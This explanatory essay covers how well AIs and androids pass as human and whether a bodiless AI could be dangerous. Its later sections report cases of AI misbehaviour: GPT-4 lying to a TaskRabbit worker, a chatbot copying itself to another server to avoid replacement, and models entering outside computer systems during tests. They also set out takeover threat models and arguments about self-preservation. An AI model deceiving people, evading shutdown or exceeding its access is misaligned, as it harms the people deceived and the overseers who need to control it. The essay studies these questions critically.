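The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Judges who label humans as machines at the same rate as they label machines correctly have a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are. Judges have a d′ of 1 if, for example, they correctly identify 69% of machines but mistake 31% of humans for machines.

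In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans 67% of the time. This gives a d′ of 0.34, where d′ measures how well judges could tell machines from people and 0 means they couldn't. Judges correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 78% of the time, for a d′ of 1.21. These figures are rough because they pool all the judges, but they suggest that people still had a slight ability to detect GPT-4, so the paper's title, "People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test", overstates the result a little.

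The false-alarm rate is also strikingly high. After talking to a human for five minutes, people decided 33% of the time that they had been talking to a computer.

### Voices, faces and video calls

Spoken conversation has been harder for machines. *Human or Machine?*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a Turing test of nine systems that listen and answer aloud. The researchers recorded volunteers talking to the systems and to each other, then asked 397 people to judge the recordings in an online game. They collected 2,968 judgements, and no system passed.

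This is a fairly lenient test, since a listener can't interrupt a recording with an awkward question. The systems mostly understood what people were saying, but their tone of voice, emotional range and personality revealed that they were machines. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, which presents a benchmark for voice systems, reports similar problems. Voice models now reply at conversational speed, it says, but they can sound like different people as a conversation goes on and can miss a speaker's hesitation. Voice systems have been improving quickly, though, and the ones in the published test are probably well behind what is now available, so I would not be surprised if one passed soon.

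Cloned voices pass as human more easily when people hear only a short clip. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played people recordings of real voices and AI copies. Listeners thought a copy and its original were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

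Generated still photographs of faces began to pass as real earlier. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy*, showed people real and generated faces, and average accuracy was 48%, slightly below chance. Another group, who received some training and were told after each face whether they had been right, reached only 59%. Passing in a photograph is easier than the other tasks because the picture doesn't have to move or respond, and its maker can discard unconvincing attempts.

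Most of the evidence on live video comes from fraud cases. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about US$25 million after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. Police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage beforehand, in which case the fakes may not have reacted to the victim at all. The case shows that fakes can pass as real people on a video call, at least when the victim expects to see the boss. Such cases can't be used to estimate how often fakes succeed, because nobody counts the calls on which the victim noticed something wrong and hung up.

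### An android in a café

The most thorough in-person test of an android took place in 2009. Its most quoted result, from the 2011 abstract of *An android in the field*, is that almost half of the subjects mistook the android for a human. Astrid von der Pütten and colleagues later gave a full account in a chapter of *Geminoid Studies* (Ishiguro and Dalla Libera, 2018), and its details make the result less impressive.

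The android was Geminoid HI-1, a copy of Hiroshi Ishiguro. Ishiguro and Nishio write in *Building artificial humans to understand humans* that it has 50 air-driven actuators, 13 of them in the face, but cannot walk and stays seated. In August 2009, the researchers sat it at a small table in a café in Linz, Austria, with a laptop in front of it, as if it were a customer working. Nothing warned visitors that they might meet a robot. Most of them came out of a lift and passed the table on their way to the bar, where an interviewer asked what they had noticed. The team filmed 91 people who met the android, for an average of 58 seconds each.

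Fifty of the 91 said that they had seen a robot. Eighteen thought that they had seen a man, and most of those didn't believe the interviewer who told them otherwise. The other 23 had noticed nothing unusual. "Almost half" combines the last two groups, which come to 41 people, or 45%. (The chapter's discussion gives 43, perhaps because it includes two people who failed to notice the real Ishiguro when he took a turn at the table.)

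The people who noticed nothing shouldn't really count as fooled. Some may have seen the android and taken it for an ordinary customer, but others may not have looked at it at all, in which case its appearance made no difference. On a stricter count, 18 of the 91 people (20%) still thought the android was human when the interviewer stopped them. Another 18 had thought so at first but realised their mistake, so the android fooled 36 people (40%) for at least a moment.

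Only 16 of the 91 people met the android under remote control, although people sometimes attribute its success to a hidden operator. For the other 75, it either idled (breathing, blinking and sometimes shifting its posture) or used face-tracking software to look up at people who faced it.

| What the android did | People | Average time spent near it | People who spoke to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
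| Idled and looked at the laptop | 30 | 5 seconds | 0 |
| Looked up at faces automatically | 45 | 17 seconds | 5 |
| Looked up and talked, under remote control | 16 | 39 seconds | 7 |

The more eye contact the android made, the more likely people were to recognise it as a robot. The researchers think eye contact made people stay longer, which gave them more time to notice its jerky movements. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, but people may also have stayed longer because they had already recognised it as a robot and wanted to look at it. People weren't randomly assigned to groups either. The team changed the android's behaviour from day to day, and fewer people agreed to take part on days when it was controlled remotely.

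When people explained how they had recognised the robot, 21 mentioned its stiff posture or abrupt movements, 14 its hands and 5 its masklike face. A few waved at it or pulled faces to see what it would do. Twelve people who knew it was a robot said they had gone to get a coffee or something to eat first.

None of the seven people who met the real Ishiguro called him a robot. But with so few people, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as a third, so we can't calculate a useful d′ from the study.

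A few weeks later, the android appeared as an exhibit at the Ars Electronica festival in the same building. For *Exploring the Uncanny Valley with Geminoid HI-1 in a Real-World Application*, Becker-Asano, Ogawa and colleagues (2010) interviewed 24 visitors who had talked to it while Becker-Asano operated it. Nine of them (37.5%) reported an uncanny feeling, and seven (29%) said they had enjoyed the conversation. One visitor was amused until he discovered he was talking to a robot, and then found it weird. These interviews are useful evidence of how people feel about the android, but they don't measure how well it passes as human, because visitors to a technology festival have good reason to expect a robot.

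### Two seconds behind a curtain

Ishiguro had already tested whether people recognise an android when they only glimpse it. In an experiment that Scientific American described, he opened a curtain for two seconds and asked people to name the colour of a cloth behind it, where his android Repliee was also sitting. When Repliee kept completely still, 70% of people realised they had seen a robot, but only 30% did when it made the tiny movements that people make without thinking.

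Slight movement helped the robot behind the curtain pass as human, but larger movements seem to have made the one in the café less convincing. This would make sense if small movements are easier to copy than large ones. The two-second test also made passing easier because people were concentrating on the cloth. Without a comparison test using a real woman, it is hard to know how many people would have called her a robot. Ishiguro thought that "two seconds or 10 seconds of confusion" was possible, but not a whole day.

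Both androids predate modern chatbots. A newer one, Andrea, spent six days at the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany in the autumn of 2023, using ChatGPT to hold its own conversations. *Conversations with Andrea* (Heisler and Becker-Asano, 2025) reports that 9 of the 44 visitors interviewed (20%) said it had looked real at first. The interviewers didn't ask about this directly, so others may have made the same mistake without mentioning it.

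Talking to Andrea must have ended any illusion that it was human. Visitors had to press and hold a button to speak, and Andrea replied only in English, after a typical pause of 5.4 seconds. Research that Heisler and Becker-Asano cite suggests that people want a robot to answer within one second. Working out the lip movements typically took 2.2 seconds, longer than the 1.3 seconds the chatbot took to produce an answer. Andrea also told visitors in many of its replies that it was an android.

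### Whose finger is on the button?

A robot can also behave like a person in one narrow respect without looking like one. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, had people play a simple button-pressing game beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that is obviously a machine. Sometimes a program controlled iCub's button presses, with reaction times that varied within a human range, and sometimes a second participant controlled them from another room. The players had to say whether the program or the person was in control.

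Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the "Turing test" fools human subjects* that after 100 rounds of the game, people guessed correctly only 50% of the time when the program was in control, but more often than chance when a person was. The team concluded that the program passed this "nonverbal Turing test".

The program passed by the team's standard, but people had some ability to tell it from a person. They said "program" half of the time when it was the program and less than half of the time when it was a person, which implies a d′ above zero. More importantly, the test covered only the timing of a finger. Nobody thought that iCub was a child, and Wells says that such robots are still far from being able to masquerade as humans.

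### What androids can do in late 2026

In 2007, Ishiguro and Nishio thought conversation was the main obstacle to passing as human. Their androids looked good enough, but AI could not keep up a long conversation, so they had a human operator control one of them, Geminoid. The operator watched two screens and spoke into a microphone while sensors tracked the corners of his mouth, and he clicked buttons to make the android nod or stare. A computer added the breathing and blinking. Language models have since largely solved the problem of what to say, and the body is now harder to imitate.

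No single machine seems to combine the abilities an android would need. XPeng's IRON walks convincingly but doesn't have a convincing face. Geminoid and Andrea have realistic faces but, like Repliee, must stay connected to a large air compressor. The museum team hid Andrea's in a bus. Electric motors would remove the need for a compressor, but Ishiguro and Nishio chose air partly because it is almost silent, while motors with gears sound like a robot.

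A convincing face is hard to make even for a robot that doesn't have to walk. Ishiguro and Nishio said that people look at the eyes first and that the wet surface of an eye is hard to reproduce. Their androids' silicone skin also lost its flexibility after a year or two. Hanson Robotics' android Sophia sang three songs with a university orchestra in Hong Kong in April 2026. Baterna (2026), in *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are*, still found its expressions eerie. But Sophia has a transparent skull, so its makers are probably not trying very hard to make it pass as a person.

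Hands are a recurring weakness. In the café, 14 people could tell from Geminoid's hands that it was a robot. Heisler and Becker-Asano mention that people who worked in an office with another android, Nadine, thought its hands were too big. Andrea can move each finger separately, but that is much easier than picking up a cup the way a person does.

Battery life limits how long a walking robot could pass as human. In 2025, the Chinese company Unitree quoted about two hours for its G1 humanoid, and 1X quoted four hours for its household robot NEO. An android that had to pass for a working day would need several private breaks to recharge. 1X also planned to have human operators guide NEO remotely through chores it hadn't learned. If a robot passes as human in a demonstration while a person controls it, the demonstration shows only that its body is convincing, because a person is still doing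 the thinking.

A pass in the total Turing test is therefore a long way off, although part of the evidence, the café study, is 17 years old. The obvious next step is to repeat it with the best android of 2026, a current voice system and enough real people at the same table to measure false alarms. The result would probably be better than 20%, at least if the android stayed seated.

### Why a suspected android is almost certainly human

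If androids walked around in public but were rare, even a very good observer would be wrong about nearly everyone they suspected. In an invented example where one passer-by in a million is an android, an observer who flags 95% of androids and 1% of humans would flag more than 10,000 humans for each android they caught. This observer would have a d′ of about 4, far better than the 0.34 of the judges who talked to GPT-4.

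Out of 100 million passers-by, 100 are androids, and the observer flags 95 of them. The observer also flags 1% of the 99,999,900 humans, or 999,999 people. Of the 1,000,094 passers-by flagged, 95 are androids, or about 1 in 10,500.

The same problem affected the empathy test in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, but it is much worse here because the androids are a thousand times rarer. For even half of the observer's accusations to be right, they could wrongly accuse only about one human in a million, and nobody can judge strangers that accurately by looking at them.

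Suppose that half of the strangers who message you online are programs as good at passing for human as GPT-4 was in 2024, and that you are as good at spotting them as the judges in that test. You would flag 46% of the programs and 33% of the people, so about 58% of your suspicions would be correct. In the street only one in 10,500 would be, even though you would be much better at telling machines from people there. Online you would also miss more than half of the programs, so you would risk trusting machines as well as accusing humans.

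### A woman taken for a robot

People have also started to make the opposite mistake to the café visitors, taking a human for a robot. Dalaotian, a Chinese performer with about five million followers, dresses as a robot in a metallic silver bodysuit, pale blue contact lenses and a short wig. A video of her spread on Reddit in August 2026, and The Daily Dot's *'I Am Real Human'* (2026) reported that her appearance and mechanical movements had left viewers wondering whether she was human. In one clip, a man asks her whether she is real. In others, passers-by seem to stop and stare with their mouths open.

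Anyone who took her for a robot raised a false alarm, in signal detection terms. We can't easily tell how many people did, because the only evidence is clips that somebody chose to post, and people who knew she was human would still stare at a very tall woman in a silver suit. She was also trying to be mistaken for a robot. The 1% in the invented example refers to ordinary passers-by, and a costume like hers would push the rate far higher.

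Still, the confusion is easier to understand in 2026 than it would have been ten years earlier. People who have seen videos of humanoid robots walking smoothly have some reason to think that a figure like Dalaotian might be one. The viewers who insisted that IRON was a woman in a suit made the opposite mistake. Both groups had little to go on except a short video and their own idea of what robots can do.

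Asking whether someone is human doesn't settle the matter either. Dalaotian truthfully told the man in the clip, "I am real human", but GPT-4.5 would have said much the same in 2025 when it was playing its human character.

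## Whether an AI needs a body to be dangerous

The best-known warnings about losing control of AI don't involve a robot body. This matters because no android can yet pass as human in person, so a danger that depended on one would be some way off. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, wrote that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". This is convincing for theft, fraud and sabotage. The larger and more lasting the supposed harm, the more support the claim needs, because the power stations and chip factories that an AI relies on still depend on people.

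### From an internet connection to the physical world

The argument has three steps:

1. An AI with an internet connection can reach other computers, money and people.
2. It can then get physical things done by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people, or by operating machines that already exist.
3. If it is capable enough, it can combine many such actions into very large effects, up to taking control away from humans, without a robot of its own.

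Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website that an AI could be dangerous without a body. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page on the site, they write that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* adds that people already operate factories, direct air traffic and perform surgery from a distance, so an AI with the right equipment could too.

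Some of the equipment an AI would need to cause harm without a body is already in place. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that workers in a highly automated warehouse follow a computer's instructions about what to pack. An AI that controlled the computer could send goods anywhere without the workers noticing anything odd. An AI that controlled a popular map service could cause traffic jams by giving drivers bad directions.

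One of the two main explanations of how an AI could go from such actions to world-changing ones relies on superior intelligence. The Future of Life Institute imagines an AI that outsmarts financial markets, manipulates leaders and invents weapons people can't understand. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's famous example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no aim of hurting people, but it ends up turning everything, including them, into paperclips because it can use the material.

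The other version of the argument is that AIs no cleverer than skilled humans could still be dangerous if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky makes it in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a population of experts on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and growing fast, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though the experts could never set foot on Earth.

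The argument that an AI could be dangerous without a body depends mostly on the jump from ordinary remote actions to very large effects. Plenty of people earn money online and pay strangers to do things in cities they have never visited, so it would be odd if a capable AI couldn't. But being able to hire a courier doesn't imply being able to defeat an army. The Future of Life Institute supports the jump by saying that humans control tigers because we are smarter, which is true, but we also have guns and fences, which took a long time to develop. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions they leave open.

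The argument also concerns only what an AI could do. Whether it would want to is a separate dispute, though "want" here can mean no more than acting toward a goal. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the sense that it steers toward a target, and that is enough to endanger the person it is chasing.

### What has happened so far

The most famous case of an AI getting a human to act for it is less impressive than it sounds. In the popular version, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it hired a person through the odd-job website TaskRabbit to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

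Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports from the transcripts that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a credit card and the name "Mary Brown". They also used the website for it and prompted it when it lost track. GPT-4 came up with the excuse about its eyesight itself. The test is therefore decent evidence that a model could write a lie that worked on a person, but very weak evidence that it could plan and carry out the whole operation.

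People have since made the hiring part easier. The Blaze's *AI bots are hiring humans now* describes RentAHuman.ai, a site where AI agents can post small paid jobs such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. One job is to hold up a sign saying that an AI paid you to hold it, which suggests that some of this is a publicity stunt. The site's existence also doesn't show how often agents post jobs without a person telling them to.

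Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of AI gathering crowds. In one, language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In another, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The paradegoers believed false information, as people always have, and no AI was trying to assemble them. But a system with a purpose could exploit the same credulity.

The most direct evidence that an AI without a body can get into systems its developers didn't mean it to use comes from 2026, when several AI companies reported that their models had entered other people's computer systems during tests. Those tests should have affected only the companies running them. The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI could take over, because keeping control of a computer after its owner notices is much harder than getting into it, and controlling a country is harder still.

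### Who would run the power stations?

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, has made a practical objection to the argument that an AI could be dangerous without a body. In a reply to readers, he asked how a hostile AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army. He argued that a large factory would need a permit, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. A remote island would first need a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Lee thought small secret workshops could produce rifles, but he doubted that they could produce what an army would need to win a global war.

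This is a good objection to the idea of a secret robot army, but an AI might not need to build its army in secret. Lee agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he proposed keeping it away from weapons and key infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies may well do the opposite, handing fleets of robots to their AIs and feeling proud of their boldness.

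Computers need electricity, replacement parts and repairs, all of which people currently provide, so an AI that killed everyone too early would soon shut down. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats self-sufficiency as a milestone in AI development. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its machines would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them. They would also have to cope with surprises such as geomagnetic storms.

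Cotra and Lee debated the timing in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about how advanced the bodies of today's humanoid robots are. Cotra suspects that the bodies are nearly good enough and that the software limits the robots. Lee thinks the bodies are a long way off, especially the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes a fine sense of touch that robots lack. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a very capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots.

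A rough calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. If factories make 10,000 suitable robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, and will pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. This fits Lee's estimate quite well. If the doubling has already begun, Cotra's forecast looks much less far-fetched, at least if ten million robots would be enough. If suitable robots don't exist yet, nobody can say when the doubling will begin.

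Lee also worries about repairs. In the same example, if each robot broke for good after a week, the number of working robots would reach any given level nearly seven years after the total ever made did. On paper this only delays growth, but in practice nobody would keep doubling production of a robot that lasts a week. Lee gives Starship as a cautionary example. He saw its delivery robots working well on a university campus six years earlier, and although the company has grown, its robots still aren't everywhere.

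Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

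Self-sufficiency matters less if the AI wants control and doesn't need to kill everyone. Cotra notes that an AI could plausibly take over while still relying on people for physical work. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its orders, and that this could happen a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

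The number of people an AI would need therefore matters. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that far, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. Even if a mine in Chile needs a person for only 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine. Nobody seems to have mapped the supply chain well enough to say who is right.

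Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions that their scenarios would require. In one exception, Thorstad argued that AI progress will run into resource limits and the laws of physics. The criticism is fair, but they searched only two scholarly databases, in September 2024. Much of the detailed debate about mines and chip factories, including that between Cotra and Lee, has taken place in newsletters and magazines.

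In a Planned Obsolescence post on the stages of automation, Cotra points out that every major industry today would produce nothing without humans. Farm machines are extremely productive, but they would sit idle without people. She expects AI to automate AI research first, then use the gains to automate chip and power production. By the end, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI could easily take over. If she is right, people would openly build the machines that serve as AI's body, for ordinary commercial reasons.

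### Can a machine care about surviving without a living body?

Some cognitive scientists accept that software can do damage but deny that it could ever fight for its own survival. Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the main figures in the "enactive" approach to the mind, told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need a body to care whether it survived. He meant a body, not necessarily humanoid, whose parts depend on each other and on their surroundings, and which falls apart if it stops maintaining itself.

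The idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the way living things continually rebuild themselves. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together, and it dies if the membrane lets in too much or too little. Things are therefore good or bad for the cell, whether or not it can think. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) calls this fragile condition precariousness and studies a toy example, the glider, which is a small pattern that moves across the grid in the computer simulation Game of Life.

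A chatbot isn't precarious in this way, because it doesn't break down when it says the wrong thing. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't practise, but can overheat when it practises them. Such a robot might ask to put off a job until the next day. It would care about itself before its user's goals, so it would be much less useful than the systems companies now sell.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) similarly argues from evolution that language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, because they produce things for people and take their goals from users. A river does nothing to keep from drying up, but a thirsty animal looks for water because its ancestors would have died out otherwise.

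The usual reply is that an AI can have a reason to stay switched on without caring about its life, because being turned off would stop it from finishing almost any job. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) credits this idea, called instrumental convergence, to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton likewise told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls the result a "functional analogue of self-preservation". It also argues that language models seem passive mainly because companies built them to wait for requests, and that systems which run continuously will start more actions by themselves.

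Critics doubt that intelligent systems reason this way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, observed that a person you send for coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* calls the shutdown argument "too clever by half" because it relies on an ambiguous notion of a goal. Heylighen objects on mathematical grounds that the number of possible consequences in the real world grows so fast as more things interact that no computer could calculate the best way to maximise paperclips or anything else.

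Heylighen's point counts against a perfect maximiser, but a system doesn't need to be perfect to be dangerous. Chess programs can't examine every possible game either, yet they beat the best human players. Recognising that a shutdown would interrupt a task is also much easier than calculating the best possible future. Mitchell's coffee example is stronger, although people who fetch coffee have many other goals and a sense of proportion, which AI developers are trying to give their systems.

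Experiments haven't settled whether an AI needs a body to be dangerous. In one test, which Hinton apparently described in a lecture, a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Quanta Magazine found that the researchers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered, so the test can't show that the model would have resisted without such an instruction. The result is still worrying because a careless user could easily type something similar.

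Writers disagree even about what follows from the biology. Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, claims that AI is already alive by any working biological definition, which Di Paolo would presumably dispute. *Modelling the Threat from AI* accepts that today's systems only pursue goals others give them, but considers lifelike agency in machines a nearer threat than superintelligence. Bacteria and slime moulds, for example, look after themselves without being intelligent.

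Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to care, and his objection counts against the idea that a chatbot fears death. It counts much less against the idea that a system pursuing a task might interfere with people trying to stop it. Mitchell herself said that an AI with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

### Pulling the plug

Even if an AI resisted, people control the electricity, so a program on one machine is easy to stop. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the crew plans to disconnect HAL, which controls the ship's life support, but nobody has to give a real computer that control.

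An AI is harder to shut down if it has copied itself, and copying costs far less than building a body. But the copies would need suitable computers, and the most capable models need a lot of expensive hardware. The AI would have to steal or rent this hardware without anyone tracing the theft or the payments. That is easier to hide than a tank factory, but it isn't clear how much easier.

People might also not want to switch an AI off. When OpenAI withdrew its chatbot model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though Yudkowsky and Soares note that it hadn't been trying to win their loyalty. People who believe that AI can feel, as a sizeable minority of Americans already did in 2023, may hesitate too. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Ciaunica (2026) argues against such hesitation on the grounds that an AI begging for its life would only be imitating feeling,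 because conscious experience requires a living organism. According to Futurism's *Drive to Survive*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opposes giving AI systems rights because people might then not be allowed to shut them down.

The last problem is that a hospital or power company that depends on an AI system can't turn it off without harming its patients or customers. Switching the AI off is therefore a good answer for as long as people notice the problem early, agree on what to do and can manage without the system. There is little direct evidence on how long that will be.

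### The dangers of real robots

Robots can still be dangerous. Software can send instructions to a person or a machine, but a robot can break someone's arm by itself. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching Convergent Robotics, an organisation that will look for weaknesses in robots and ways to make them safe, write that digital intelligence reaches the physical world "only through human hands". This leaves out the warehouses and other automated systems that computers already run, but they are right that a robot takes the place of a person who might have refused or noticed a mistake.

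Robots had killed people long before they could hold a conversation. In 1979, the arm of a parts-moving robot struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car, an example of embodied AI, weighed about two tonnes, and US investigators found that its software had never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Neither machine looked human or was trying to hurt anyone.

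Humanoid robots add the risk of falling over, as IRON did in a Shenzhen shopping mall. A robot twice as tall as another of the same build weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground, or a child, with about 16 times the energy. The poor sense of touch that Lee described is also a safety problem in a home, because the robot can't tell how hard it is gripping someone's wrist.

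Factories can put a dangerous machine behind a fence and train everyone who works near it. A household robot has to move among children, pets and visitors, and it may carry cameras into every room. If it takes orders through a language model, people may be able to word requests in ways that get it to break its safety rules, as researchers have already done with some robots. If a remote operator helps with the chores, as 1X planned for NEO, the family also has to trust that operator and the network connection.

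Armed drones are the clearest example of machines built to kill. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any of them had chosen and killed a person by itself. Campaigners want to ban such weapons, which are dangerous because they are cheap, fast and able to act without a human decision, and looking human would not make them more dangerous.

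An android in disguise is frightening because people don't know what it is. A car, a factory arm or a drone is plainly a machine, and the danger comes from its speed and strength, the faults in its software and the people who give it orders. Engineers can reduce some of these dangers with speed limits, emergency stops, better sensors and secure connections, but a test for spotting hidden androids, like the one in Dick's novel, would not have saved Williams or Herzberg.

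AI software could also use robots to cause harm. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI in a data centre could take over robots by hacking them or by tricking the people in charge, and that the longer AI takes to become capable, the more robots will be available. It could briefly control many robots without having a body of its own, and a delivery robot or a forklift might be more useful to it than a robot that looks human.

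## Whether robot images distort the public's priorities among AI risks

An AI doesn't need a body to do harm, and the robots that have killed people looked nothing like humans. Someone who pictures AI as an android might therefore put the wrong dangers first. But the android image distorts people's ranking of risks only if it moves that ranking away from a stated benchmark.

Critics worry about three different effects. Stories about machines taking over might distract people from harms that AI already causes. Robot images might make serious dangers look silly. Or seeing a robot's body might make people worry more about physical injury and less about damage that software does out of sight. The first effect would increase worry about losing control of AI and the second would reduce it, so they could partly cancel out.

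### Which ranking is the right one?

Suppose people rank four risks, and a film about a rogue android moves loss of control from last place to first. One way to measure the distortion is to add up how many places each risk is from its benchmark rank, before and after the film, and see whether the total rises or falls. The ranks below are invented.

| Risk | Before the film | After the film | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
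| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lost jobs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Biased decisions | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The total rises from 2 to 6 against benchmark A, which means the film distorted people's priorities, but it falls from 6 to 2 against benchmark B, which means the film corrected them. Whether robot images distort the debate therefore depends on how serious loss of control is, and experts disagree about that.

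Expert opinion is still the obvious benchmark for the public's priorities, but experts' answers depend heavily on the question they are asked. Karanam and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the written answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, came 16th (3.4%). Only 0.7% mentioned being unable to tell AI from humans, and Karanam's example of this worry is mainly about online conversations.

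As Karanam says, the results are a corrective to media hype about extinction, but the low figure is partly due to how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control (whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control) was a separate category, with another 4.0%. Adding disempowerment and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems brings the total to about 10%, about the same as malicious use. That total may count some answers twice, because the shares in the full list add up to about 137%.

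A researcher's top worry also may not be the risk they consider largest. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an older survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI with human-level intelligence would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, which would put extinction at or near the top of almost any list of risks. A researcher who believes this could still name fraud as their main worry, because fraud is happening now or because they can do something about it.

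In *Perception gaps in risk, benefit, and value between experts and public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) directly compared the views of 1,100 German adults with those of 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 short statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The risk scale runs from −100 (low) to +100 (high).

| In ten years, AI… | Experts' risk rating | Public's risk rating | Difference |
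| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is misused by criminals | 77.8 | 68.4 | −9.4 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 | −24.1 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 43.9 | 57.2 | +13.3 |
| destroys humanity | 30.7 | 42.3 | +11.6 |
| drives cars independently | −11.1 | 36.1 | +47.2 |
| flies and lands aircraft | −13.0 | 37.0 | +50.0 |
| Average of all 71 | 19.3 | 34.7 | +15.4 |

The public and the experts both gave criminal misuse the highest risk rating. The public rated most other things as riskier than the experts did, by 15 points on average, so only a much larger or smaller gap suggests different priorities. For loss of control and extinction, the gap was slightly smaller than average. By this measure, the public doesn't rank takeover too high, though it does seem to rank self-driving vehicles too high and bias too low.

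The likelihood ratings show a different pattern. On a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), the experts rated AI destroying humanity at −76 and the public rated it at −20. For AI escaping human control, the experts gave −24 and the public +18. Someone could therefore cite the likelihood ratings to argue that films have misled people about takeover, or the risk ratings to argue the opposite. The experts' risk ratings are also hard to interpret. They rated AI destroying humanity as far less risky than AI writing the news (70.2), which makes sense only if they were taking into account how unlikely they thought that outcome was.

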